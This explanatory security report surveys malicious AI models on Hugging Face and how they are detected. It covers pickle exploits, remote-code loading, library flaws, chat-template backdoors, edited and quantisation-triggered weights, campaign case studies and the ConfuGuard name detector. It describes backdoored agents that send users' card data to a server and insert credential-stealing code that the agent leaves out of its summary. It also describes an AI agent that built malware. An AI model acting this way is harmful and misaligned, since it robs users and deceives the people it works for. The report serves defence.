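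In its July disclosure, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (the small applications it hosts). It was more definite about its own packages and container images, which it had verified as clean. OpenAI's August report offers some support for the finding on models, since its summary of the damage to Hugging Face lists servers, credentials, internal data and source code, but no altered public models. The agents did write to public dataset repositories, which they used to pass commands and store stolen data.

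The agents were looking for test answers, which may be why they left the models alone. If any of the 14 tokens belonged to the publisher of a popular model, an intruder could have used it to alter that model without going any further into Hugging Face's systems.

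## What can a malicious model do once it is downloaded?

A malicious model can run code on the user's machine or give answers the attacker has chosen. Code is the more immediate danger, because it runs with the same rights as the program that loaded the model. On a developer's machine, it may be able to read passwords and cloud account keys. An attacker can get code to run while a program reads the weights, sets up the model or handles a conversation, or can persuade the user to run it. Most precautions work at only one of these points.

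### Pickle files

When a program saves an object as a pickle file, the object's `__reduce__` method can specify a function and the values to pass to it. The program that loads the file calls that function. In a legitimate file, the function might build a table of numbers, but an attacker can choose one that runs system commands before anyone uses the model.

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 15 model formats. It rated pickle and four related Python formats as vulnerable to this kind of attack, four TensorFlow and Keras formats as partly vulnerable, and the other six, including Safetensors and GGUF, as safe.

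They also built a scanner and ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at the financial company Ant Group. Among more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets, it found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset-loading scripts. Some gave an outsider remote control of the machine, and others stole browser passwords or collected information about the system. That is about one model in 7,700, but the scanner could count only attacks it recognised, and the Hub has more than quadrupled in size since then.

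Safetensors stops this attack if the user's program refuses to fall back on pickle, but leaving `trust_remote_code` off does not stop it. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting is meant to make pickle files safe to load. In April 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw that let a specially made file run code even with this setting on, according to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*.

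### Python files in the repository

A model that needs its own code lists the Python files in its configuration file. If the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`, Transformers runs those files to build the model before it reads any weights, so storing the weights as safetensors doesn't protect against this code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a malicious repository that contained no weights.

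Leaving the option off stops the attack, but a model that needs the code won't load. The user then has to read the code, trust the publisher or choose another model. Pinning the version keeps the code from changing after the user has read it, but doesn't protect the user if that version was already malicious.

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) measured how many models come with custom code that loading libraries can run in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*. They collected the file lists and tags of every repository on five model-sharing platforms. They counted a repository if it had the tag `custom_code` or contained Python files with the names that loading libraries look for. They counted every repository on OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision models, because it has its own loading library.

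| Platform | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

The total of 46,097 repositories is probably an overcount, because some may contain a Python file with a matching name that the model doesn't need. The method also gives a model that nobody uses the same weight as a very popular one. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models, includes custom code, so the share of users who face this choice could be well above 1.74%.

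Siddiq and colleagues then identified 67,009 of 128,487 Python files that could run during loading and checked them for problems with several automatic tools. On Hugging Face, Bandit flagged 7.7% of the repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings were assert statements, which check assumptions and are rarely dangerous. Semgrep flagged 4.6%, and its most common finding was code that opens saved objects unsafely, for example with pickle.

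The researchers also used a tool called YARA to search for known malware patterns. It found matches in 7.0% of the repositories, but 83% of the matches were markers of a file format for 3D graphics, and most of the other common ones were signs of virtual machines. The study therefore found little evidence of malware, although it did find plenty of careless code.

It also found, in 612 relevant online discussions, that some developers misunderstood `trust_remote_code`. Some thought the option only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning and believed that choosing a version also turned it on. As of October 2025, none of the five platforms offered comprehensive isolation for code that runs during loading.

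### Flaws in the loading libraries

A flaw in a library can let a model run code even when the user has left `trust_remote_code` off. Pluto Security found such a flaw in Transformers, listed as CVE-2026-4372.

The flaw involved kernels, pieces of code that speed up a model's calculations. Since March 2025, Transformers has been able to download kernels from the Hub. When the library read a model's configuration file, it copied every entry into its own settings, including those meant only for internal use. One internal setting selected the kernel for attention, the calculation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. If that setting's value looked like a repository name, the library downloaded the repository and ran its Python code without checking `trust_remote_code`.

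An attacker therefore needed only a repository with harmful code and a normal-looking model whose configuration had one extra line. Hugging Face's developers had partly anticipated the problem. The library discarded the public version of this setting when it read a downloaded configuration, but kept the internal version.

The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines that had the optional `kernels` package installed. The latest available version was vulnerable for 187 days, until Hugging Face released version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026. Version 5.3.0 ignores the internal setting in downloaded files, and runs kernels from outside Hugging Face's official collection only if the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists all versions before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, but Pluto Security explains that the vulnerable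 code path did not exist before 4.56.0.

Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions during those months. The number of exposed machines was far smaller, because the `kernels` package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, and automated systems often download a package repeatedly. The real attack that Pluto Security cites as a warning, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, did not use this flaw.

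Many users were slow to install the fix. The release notes listed a security vulnerability among routine kernel changes without explaining how serious it was. The public CVE entry followed 81 days later, when vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. In June, OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) recorded another flaw in Transformers 5.2.0. This flaw let the configuration of one type of image-matching model override the user's refusal to run outside code.

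Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, had a similar weakness. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, traced it to the order of two steps. The library checked for custom code while downloading a model but decided what code to run later, so an attacker could exploit any difference between the two steps.

Zaban and Shani found two such differences. If the user had not asked for custom code, a bug made the later step look for a file with a particular default name, which the check ignored. A repository that included that file could run its code and still return a working model.

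A second attack depended on timing. Diffusers requested the configuration first and the remaining files about 0.3 seconds later, and each request fetched the latest version. Someone who controlled a popular repository could repeatedly add harmful code and quickly remove it, until a few users' downloads had the code added between the two requests. Pinning prevents this, because both requests then fetch the same version.

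GitHub user Vancir reported three more variants. In one, the model came from one repository and the custom code from another, but the library checked only the first. The other two affected models loaded from a local folder, because the library then skipped the download step, which included the check. Downloading a model in advance therefore offered no protection against these two.

Hugging Face fixed the Diffusers flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026, by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. Updating protects against known flaws but not unreported ones, so Pluto Security recommends loading models in an isolated environment with no access to passwords or outgoing connections.

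### Chat templates

Zhao and colleagues' safe rating for GGUF covered only code injection, and even that had already had an exception. In May 2024, the researcher Patrick Peng disclosed that chat templates could run system commands through llama-cpp-python, a program that opens GGUF files. Its developers fixed this by restricting what templates can do.

A restricted template can still change the model's input. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to ordinary templates without changing the weights. The altered templates worked as before unless a user's message contained a chosen phrase, in which case they inserted a hidden instruction above the rest of the model's input.

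In one experiment, the phrase was "please answer precisely" and the instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers tested 18 models with the original and altered templates, both with and without the phrase, using 500 factual questions each time. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the altered template was used with the phrase, and changed by less than two percentage points otherwise. The wrong answers sounded reasonable. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

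AI agents can do more damage because they act on the instruction. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent a model whose template reacted to the words on a payment form. In all four runs that reached the payment page, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. In another test, asking a coding agent to make a web application "production ready" led it to add a script that stole credentials from the application's users. The agent did not mention the script in its summary.

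These were demonstrations, but attackers have since used the method. In the campaigns that Düzgün found, altered templates made models offer users a harmful command to paste, or contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script. Loading the files did nothing by itself (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026). To cause harm, the attack needed a user to paste the command or an agent with permission to run the script.

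Restricting templates doesn't prevent them from adding malicious instructions, since adding text to the model's input is their normal function. Filters against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message or web page, don't help much because the template adds its text separately. One such defence reduced the attack's success against an agent from 83% to 36%, but left the agent unable to complete any of its ordinary tasks.

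Comparing the template with the original publisher's version reveals any added lines. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that the repository can show clean code while the GGUF file contains something else, so the user has to extract the template from the downloaded file. Companies also change templates for legitimate reasons, so a difference doesn't prove an attack, but the new lines should be read. Alternatively, the user can set the program to ignore the built-in template and use a reviewed one.

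### Instructions in the model card

An attacker may not need any of these techniques if the user will run a script. `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` included a file called `loader.py`, which downloaded password-stealing malware onto Windows machines. According to HiddenLayer, the people at risk were those who had downloaded the repository and run either `loader.py` or another file, `start.bat`.

If a model card includes instructions to run a separate script, no setting in the loading library protects the user, because the user starts the script separately from the library. Most models load without such a script, so a request to run one is a reason to read it first or to run it only on an isolated machine.

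### Which precautions work where

| Route | Accepting only Safetensors | `trust_remote_code` off | Updated libraries | Isolation from passwords and the internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Stops it | No effect | Fix the known `weights_only` flaw | Limits the damage |
| Python files in the repository | No effect | Stops it | No effect | Limits the damage |
| Library flaw | No effect on the flaws described here | Bypassed | Stop known flaws | Limits the damage |
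| Chat template | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits an agent's actions, but not false answers |
| Script in the model card | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits the damage if the script runs there too |

### Altered weights

An attacker can also change the model's weights. The file then contains no harmful code, so the model can give the attacker's answers even if every precaution in the table works.

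The best-known demonstration is PoisonGPT, which the French company Mithril Security published in July 2023. Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model from EleutherAI, using Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which makes a small change to the weights to replace one fact the model has learned. They made the model name the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon, while it continued to answer other questions normally.

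They uploaded the altered model under the misspelled namespace `EleuterAI`. To see whether routine testing would reveal the edit, they ran both the original and the altered model on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark. The two models' accuracy differed by only 0.1%.

That is a weak test of whether anyone could detect the change, since ToxiGen has nothing to do with the moon landing. But it does show that a model containing a false fact can pass a general benchmark, and a tester who doesn't know which fact to ask about may never find it. Huynh and Hardouin did not measure whether the false name deceived anyone. They were also promoting their own product for proving where models come from.

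Hugging Face disabled the repository after the model had been publicly described as malicious. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, Huynh later said that Mithril Security had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but had not mentioned the planned upload. He called the model "mostly an educational example with little impact".

Checking the publisher's name would have exposed this copy. So would comparing the hash of its weights with that of EleutherAI's original, because any edit changes the hash. That comparison is less useful for the many models that people have adapted or converted for legitimate reasons, since their weights also differ from the original. Retraining the model to check it isn't practical. Huynh and Hardouin note that small random differences in hardware and software make it almost impossible to reproduce the same weights, even with the full training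 procedure.

A later attack makes testing even harder. Most people who run models at home use quantised versions, whose weights have been rounded to make the files smaller. In 2025, *Mind the Gap* presented the first attack on the quantisation methods used for GGUF files. Different original weights can round to the same values, so the researchers could train models that appeared harmless at full precision but misbehaved after quantisation. The attack worked on three language models and nine types of GGUF quantisation.

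A malicious model can pass tests at full precision and become harmful only when it is quantised. A volunteer could test the original, find nothing wrong, convert it in good faith and publish a harmful file. Users therefore need to test the file they will run, not just the full-precision model.

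## How common are these attacks, and what have the known ones done?

Researchers have tried to measure the problem by counting names that resemble a popular model's, or by inspecting files and counting those that contain something harmful. On Hugging Face, a large comparison of names counted 1,574 models, while the most recent inspection of files found five.

### Similar names

At the Internetware conference in June 2025, a team from Beijing University of Technology and Huazhong University of Science and Technology presented the first large study of deceptive names on Hugging Face. The team compared 1,020,755 models with the 100 most downloaded, and 219,812 datasets with the top 100 trending. They also searched 127,011 organisations for imitations, then estimated how many of the look-alikes were suspicious, using a different standard for each group.

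| | Models | Datasets | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number examined | 1,020,755 | 219,812 | 127,011 |
| Look-alikes found | 1,574 | 625 | 302 |
| Look-alikes as a share of all examined | 1 in 649 | 1 in 352 | 1 in 421 |
| Standard for a suspicious look-alike | Suspicious and harmful characteristics | Signs of deliberate impersonation | Explicit malicious intent |
| Share of look-alikes that met it | 10.4% | 42.2% | 4.8% |
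| Approximate number | 164 | 264 | 14 or 15 |
| Suspicious cases as a share of all examined | 1 in 6,200 | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,800 |

These figures use different standards, so they don't show that datasets are more dangerous than models. Someone can deliberately impersonate a publisher and still upload harmless data. The dataset figure is also less certain because it comes from a sample of the look-alikes. The figure for organisations may come from a sample too, since no whole number out of 302 rounds to 4.8%.

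About nine in ten of the look-alike models showed no suspicious characteristics, so a similar name is weak evidence of an attack.

The study will also have missed some attacks because it made comparisons with only 100 popular models. That leaves out imitations of all other models, including most new releases, which need time to become popular. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, for example, was at most a few weeks old when somebody imitated it in May 2026.

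### Harmful files

Düzgün's scan of 26 November 2026 covered every public model repository on Hugging Face, but looked only for chat templates that secretly add instructions and for data hidden after the end of the weights. Of the 3.27 million repositories, 226,310 held GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights between them, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. The scan examined 572,184 templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

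The five malicious repositories came from two accounts. They make up about one in 655,000 of all model repositories, or about one in 45,000 of those with GGUF files.

The two counts, 1,574 models and five, measured different things, so they don't show that the problem shrank. The Internetware researchers searched by name, and most of the models they found may have been harmless. Düzgün examined files, and would have passed over a model with a deceptive name if its template was clean and nothing was hidden at the end of the file. A search by name would likewise have missed the five malicious models, because their accounts, `Mir2k` and `timdedid`, don't resemble the name of any well-known publisher.

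Zhao and colleagues had earlier found about one malicious model in 7,700. The Internetware team's rate for suspicious models is close to this, but probably by coincidence, because Zhao and colleagues searched for harmful code regardless of the model's name.

All three counts also miss attacks that ended before the researchers looked. Some malicious repositories last less than a day, so a scan on a single day will find only a fraction of the year's total. Düzgün's count of five is best read as a minimum for one kind of attack on one day.

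The older figures also can't safely be scaled up to today's Hub. Applying the Internetware rate to 3.27 million models would give about 530 suspicious ones, but the researchers compared names with a fixed list of 100 targets, and imitations of those targets may not have grown in number as fast as the site.

These rates don't measure a particular user's chance of loading a malicious model. A developer who uses only a few famous models from their publishers' own accounts runs much less risk than someone who tries whatever is new. Popularity also matters, because one malicious repository at the top of the trending list can reach more people than a hundred obscure ones.

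### False company accounts, 2024

By April 2024, the AI security company Protect AI had found a number of fake company accounts on Hugging Face during an ongoing check of more than 500,000 models. The company's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* lists Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson, T-Mobile and 23andMe among the impersonated companies. Several of the fake accounts hosted models containing malicious code.

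One account, `alshaya`, took its name from the Alshaya Group, a multinational retailer. It offered a model called `mobilenet`, the name of a well-known family of image-recognition models. Loading the file would have sent the user's environment variables to the attacker's server. Programs often keep keys for other services in these variables, so the attacker might have gained access to those services as well.

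Few outsiders would look to a retailer like Alshaya for an AI model, so the people most likely to trust this one were probably its own staff. 5stars217 also reached companies' employees this way in authorised security tests, so some of the accounts that Protect AI found may have been tests too.

The account `facebook-llama` had wider appeal because many developers look for Meta's Llama models. If a user turned on `trust_remote_code`, the Python files in its repository `custom_code` contacted an outside server. Whoever runs the server can see from such a request that the code worked, which is as useful to a tester as to an attacker. Other repositories in the account ran code in other ways, as `alshaya/mobilenet` did.

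Protect AI published no download figures, removal dates or victims for any of these accounts. The finding is good evidence that people registered company names and attached harmful code to them in 2024, but not that anyone was deceived.

### The false OpenAI release, May 2026

In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. The genuine model is named `openai/privacy-filter` (The Hacker News, 2026). The imitation, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, kept the model name but replaced `openai` with a name that sounds like an open-source project.

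The copied model card linked to OpenAI's real documentation and differed from the original only in its instruction to run a script. According to HiddenLayer, the script first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary loader. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change the malware without editing the repository.

On Windows, the command led to a program that copied passwords and cookies from web browsers, data from the chat service Discord, cryptocurrency wallets and files holding login details. It also took screenshots. The model card gave instructions for Linux and macOS too, but the command failed on those systems without showing an error, so this version of the attack would not have affected their users.

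The model had no history on the site, yet its repository gathered about 244,000 downloads (nearly four a second) and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer found that 504 of the 667 accounts that liked it were named with a first name, a surname and three digits, and 153 with an adjective, a noun and four digits. Some real people choose names like these, but they would not make up 98.5% of the accounts. HiddenLayer concluded that both the downloads and the likes were almost certainly inflated.

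HiddenLayer identified the malware on 7 May and reported it to Hugging Face, which had removed the repository by the following day. No victims have come forward publicly. Investigators might have trouble finding them, because the malware deleted some of its traces, including the scheduled task it had used to start itself.

Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user called `anthfu`. Under that account, HiddenLayer found six more repositories, including `DeepSeek-V4-Pro` and `Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-APEX-GGUF`. They contained nearly the same script, which fetched its command from the same address. The attacker had uploaded all six on 24 April, almost two weeks before HiddenLayer noticed the fake OpenAI model. Faking popularity brought `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` to the top of the trending list, but it probably also led researchers to notice the repository sooner.

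The same people may have attacked other registries. In late April, one of the web domains in this campaign also served a different program, which contacted a server used in an earlier attack. That attack used a malicious npm package called `trevlo` to install ValleyRAT, a remote-control program that security companies associate with a Chinese group known as Silver Fox. HiddenLayer thinks the two campaigns may be linked, but criminals also rent and share servers, so the overlap doesn't establish who was responsible.

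### The fake Qwen2 models, September to October 2026

The clearest evidence of harm comes from a campaign that used the name of Qwen2, an open model family from Alibaba. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven Hugging Face accounts.

The attacker presented them as small Qwen2 models for testing. Developers use such models to check that a server works before loading a full-sized one, and may not think much about where a test file comes from. The attack targeted people who run models with Xinference and GPUStack on servers with graphics cards. Its main purpose was to mine cryptocurrency, which graphics cards do well.

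The most popular repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. If a user allowed it to run code, it installed a miner disguised as a Linux system process, which restarted whenever somebody stopped it. The program also deleted any competing miners on the machine. Some versions opened a reverse shell, which could have let the attacker return later for more valuable targets than computing time.

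Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the linked accounts after complaints. Within days the attacker returned with 19 more repositories, and later added a script that could break out of a container and take over the host server.

The campaign began in September, and by 28 October `qwen2-tiny` had 28,412 downloads, nearly 90% of the campaign's total of more than 32,000. Hugging Face had blocked it by the end of the month, but this did not end the campaign, because a copy from another account, `htt0118`, was still available.

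Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl. The researchers also saw nine machines, probably in a single computing cluster, start mining at the same moment. All nine stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. These are the only apparent infections reported from the 2026 campaigns described here, apart from one that an attacker caused by accident.

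The code comments were in simplified Chinese, and the attacker used Alibaba Cloud servers. Pluto Security infers that the operator speaks Chinese and wanted money, but has not identified anyone.

### Models that an AI agent built, November 2026

The accidental infection happened on 24 November 2026. A new account published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, which looked like an adapted version of one of Meta's models but contained code for stealing credentials. According to ThreatRoundup, the software security company JFrog investigated and concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent, an attack tool called ARTEX, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in this case.

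Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The code worked as intended. It collected the machine's secrets, including the agent's API key, database password and task list, and posted them to a repository on Hugging Face. JFrog learned from the leak that the agent was also running a phishing server, but not who was directing the agent.

The attacker then uploaded nine malformed repositories to see how loading software would handle them. Five hours after the first model, the attacker published `mistral-7b-utterance` under a new account name. This second model searched for the settings of several specific database and messaging programs, so the attacker may have been targeting one company's system.

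Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day. Nine were tests, two were for storing stolen data, and only two were models that a user might have wanted to load.

JFrog had an unusual chance to look for victims because the attacker chose to collect stolen data in two Hugging Face repositories instead of on a private server. Both repositories were empty, and JFrog knew of no real victim.

The agent made a mistake that a careful person would probably have avoided, and its models seem to have harmed nobody else. But it went from one design to another within a working day. If agents make false models this easy to produce, the number of malicious repositories could rise even if each stays online for only a few hours.

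### Uncensored models, November 2026

The five GGUF models that Düzgün found in the same week had a different lure. All were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", terms for a model that somebody has altered to refuse fewer requests. KIberblick points out that such versions often don't come from the original developer, so users have to trust whoever made the change. Users also often have no official copy to compare them with.

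The account `Mir2k` created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected companies to release, such as `Qwen4-27B`. The owner may have planned to fill them when the real models came out and people began searching for them, but Hugging Face closed the account's repositories before that could happen.

The other two repositories held working models, each with a Windows program hidden at the end of the file. `Mir2k` uploaded them on 22 and 24 November, and on the 26th rewrote their chat templates to offer users a command that would start the program. Once running, it could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

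`timdedid` published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on 21 and 22 November and promoted them to people who work in computer security. The phrase "What is", which occurs in many ordinary conversations, triggered their instructions for coding agents to download a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has established what it would have done.

Hugging Face disabled all five repositories by 28 November, a day after Düzgün published the findings and about a week after the first upload. Nobody has reported an infected machine.

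Of the 2026 accounts named here, only `Open-OSS` resembled the name of the publisher it imitated. The others had an unfamiliar account name before the slash and a familiar model name after it. Their owners apparently counted on people searching for a model and paying little attention to who had uploaded it.

### What download counts can show

News reports usually measure these attacks by download counts, because Hugging Face displays them and there is little other evidence. These counts differ greatly from what investigators know about infected machines.

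| Campaign | Reported downloads | Published evidence of infection |
|---|---|---|
| `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` | About 244,000 | None |
| Fake Qwen2 models | More than 32,000 | Nine machines seen mining, and about $5,000 in the attacker's main wallet |
| `Mir2k` and `timdedid` | 2,428 by 27 November | None |
| Models built by ARTEX | Not reported | The agent's own machine |

A repository's download count is a reasonable sign of traffic, but it doesn't show how many people were behind it, because one automated system may fetch the same model every time it starts. Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 victims in the headline but explains in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people.

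An attacker can also generate downloads. The inflated count for `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` helped lure users by making the repository look popular. The real audience could still have been large. If only 1% of the downloads were genuine, that would be about 2,400, but no published evidence shows the real share.

Even a genuine download may do no harm. `Mir2k`'s two models accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. People who downloaded them before 26 November received the hidden program but not the template that would have prompted them to start it. The other 482 downloads were of the `timdedid` models, which were harmless to anyone who used them without an AI agent.

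Faisal reports that total downloads of the five models had risen to 2,807 by 28 November. Some of the extra 379 downloads came after Düzgün's article appeared, and a few may have been by researchers who wanted to study the files.

These considerations all suggest that there are fewer victims than downloads, and Düzgün and Faisal both treat the download count as an upper limit. The number of victims could still exceed it, because a company may download a model once and distribute it to many machines through an internal registry, and Hugging Face's count leaves out copies on other sites, such as the one on Ollama.

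Traces of what the malware did are better evidence. The payments to the Qwen2 attacker's wallet suggest that the miners ran somewhere long enough to earn money, and the empty storage repositories suggest that ARTEX's models had no victims by the time Hugging Face disabled them. But researchers can rarely see inside an attacker's server, so nobody except perhaps the attackers knows exactly how many people they robbed with `alshaya/mobilenet` and `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`.

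### Tests by researchers

In early 2024, JFrog found roughly 100 submissions to Hugging Face that performed hidden actions when somebody loaded them. Hugging Face had not detected any of them. Most appeared to be harmless proofs of concept from researchers or curious users, according to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024).

heise online's *Hugging Face* describes a later discovery of two models that contained malicious code and had passed the site's checks. The one that the researchers examined also gave the impression of a test, in this case of a new way to get a harmful file past the scanners.

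Mithril Security's PoisonGPT and the models that Unit 42 uploaded under abandoned names are easy to recognise as demonstrations because the companies announced them. An anonymous upload is harder to judge, because a tester and a thief may both write code that contacts an outside server, and the file may contain no sign of what its maker meant to do with the server's response.

No study has established what share of all finds are researchers' tests, so the totals can't be corrected for them. The 2024 figures probably greatly overstate the number of criminals on the site. The 2026 campaigns look more like the work of criminals. Several stole passwords or mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, and the Qwen2 operator returned after being removed, which a researcher demonstrating a weakness would have little reason to do.

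An abandoned test can still harm someone who loads it. If it connects to an outside server, the user's safety depends on its author being honest and on nobody else having taken over the server's address.

### Malware that merely uses the site

Hugging Face stores files and web pages for anyone with an account, and criminals use it to host malware unrelated to AI models. Bitdefender, an antivirus company, found Android malware in datasets on the site. The malware came with an app called TrustBastion. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* reports that the malware could record the screen, capture the phone's unlock code and show fake login pages for Alipay and WeChat.

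The TrustBastion repository disappeared in late December 2025, and a new one called Premium Club appeared almost immediately with the same underlying code. Hugging Face removed the datasets after Bitdefender reported them. The victims were phone users who wanted an app and may never have heard of Hugging Face.

A much larger case became public on 1 December 2026. JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces that advertised cheats and similar tools for computer games, along with 1,559 related GitHub repositories. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) explains that a Space can serve an ordinary web page, so the attackers did not need to include any AI.

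One of these pages offered a supposed tool for the game Roblox, and JFrog traced it to a Windows program that stole browser passwords and gaming accounts. The program could harm only visitors who ran an installer or pasted a command into Windows. JFrog did not establish how many did, and it counted pages and repositories, not infected machines.

The attackers faked popularity here too. Their GitHub accounts exchanged about 340,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), or roughly 200 per repository. On Hugging Face they used 175 accounts, most of them created in 2025. JFrog thinks they hijacked some of these, so an account's age is no more reliable a sign of safety than its number of likes.

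The 2026 campaigns that used false models involved 56 repositories, including those ARTEX used for tests and storage. Adding the game-cheat Spaces would make that total more than 60 times larger, although none of those pages deceived anyone about a model. Counting only model repositories would still inflate the total, because the game-cheat accounts also held 201 of those. Some contained the same advertisements, and the rest were empty.

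## Can a registry detect deceptive names automatically?

A program can compare a new name with thousands of well-known ones in seconds. It is harder to tell which similar names are deceptive, especially on a model registry, where honest developers publish close variants of famous names every day.

For example, Mistral published `mistralai/Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2`. An account called TheBloke converted the model to GGUF and published the result as `TheBloke/Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2-GGUF`. The part after the slash hardly changed, which helps users identify the model they are getting.

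*I see models being a whole other thing* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 108 Hugging Face users about model names and analysed the names of 14,296 models in active use. Of the 52 people who compared model names with software package names, 88% thought they differed, mainly because a model's name contains more information. About half of those who gave a reason said developers build new models directly on old ones. Around 85% of the analysed names included the model's architecture, which an adapted model usually shares with its original. A name such as `bert-base-uncased-finetuned-spam` repeats the original's full name and then adds what the developer changed.

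Attackers on software registries also add suffixes to famous names. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Move Past Typosquatting to Realistic Package Impersonation* reports that the security company Sonatype found an added suffix in 43.6% of cases, more than any other tactic. On Hugging Face, however, a rule against this would mostly flag honest users.

### How ConfuGuard works

ConfuGuard is a detector that covers Hugging Face and several software registries. Jiang and colleagues built it with a company that scans packages for its customers, but they designed it so that a registry could run it too.

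ConfuGuard compares each new name only with a list of trusted, popular names, because an attacker gains little by imitating a model that nobody uses. A Hugging Face model joins the list at 1,000 downloads, while a package on PyPI, npm or RubyGems needs 5,000 a week. Popular packages can be impostors too, so ConfuGuard compares each of them with any package that has at least ten times as many downloads.

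Counting edits would miss pairs like `meta-llama` and `facebook-llama`, so ConfuGuard also turns each name into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that related names get similar lists. The researchers started with FastText, a tool that builds embeddings partly from fragments of a word's spelling, and trained it further on about 9.1 million package names. A Hugging Face name gets two embeddings, one for the account and one for the model, because with a single embedding the system tended to report models from the same publisher as imitations of each other.

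The similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and lower when they differ. ConfuGuard looks for names within two edits of a trusted name, and for names whose cosine similarity to a trusted name is at least 0.93. For two-part names, the similarity must instead be at least 0.99 for the model's name and 0.9 for the account's, so the account's name can vary more. The researchers excluded Hugging Face names in which both parts had changed, because they had seen no such attacks there and thought few people would be fooled.

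ConfuGuard then takes the two closest trusted names and applies more than a dozen rules to filter out legitimate packages. It lowers the risk score if, for example, the new package has a clearly different purpose, shares a maintainer with the trusted one, or comes from an organisation on an approved list. A language model handles the rules that require reading a description or recognising a maintainer.

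Analysts review what remains, with help from malware scanners. PurdueDualityLab's *ConfuGuard Artifacts* (2025) includes a sample alert for a package called `matplobblib`. The alert lists the name's resemblance to `matplotlib`, a vague description and an unknown maintainer. An analyst still has to decide whether these signs amount to an attack.

### How well it works

The final version of the paper, for a 2026 conference, reports that the metadata rules cut the false-positive rate from 80% to 28%. An earlier version reported a larger drop, from 77% to 13%. That 13% was 72 wrongly flagged packages out of 543, a total that seems to include 80 packages the researchers considered real threats. Among the 463 legitimate packages alone, the rate was 16%.

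In the earlier test, the honest packages came from a list that another detector had already flagged for their names. Most new packages don't have names that resemble existing ones and would never reach the metadata rules, so ConfuGuard would flag a smaller share of all honest publishers than these rates of a sixth and a quarter.

The same test included 443 known attacks, of which ConfuGuard recognised 87%. It recognised 59% of another 136 packages that looked deceptive but contained no malware yet, and that the researchers suspected would later be used in attacks. In 32 of 240 confirmed attacks on npm (13.3%), the attackers added malware at least five days after the first release. A malware scan of the first upload would have found nothing in those packages, but a name check could have flagged them immediately.

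ConfuGuard's results in use at the partner company were less impressive. The earlier version of the paper reports that analysts reviewed 1,561 alerts and confirmed 301 attacks in three months. Only 63 of those attacks contained malware, or about one for every 25 alerts. Another 230 involved packages suspected of being set up for later attacks, and eight had other problems. The analysts labelled the remaining 1,260 alerts false, although some may have been attacks they could not confirm because the package had not yet done anything harmful. In the final version, Jiang and colleagues report 630 confirmed attacks.

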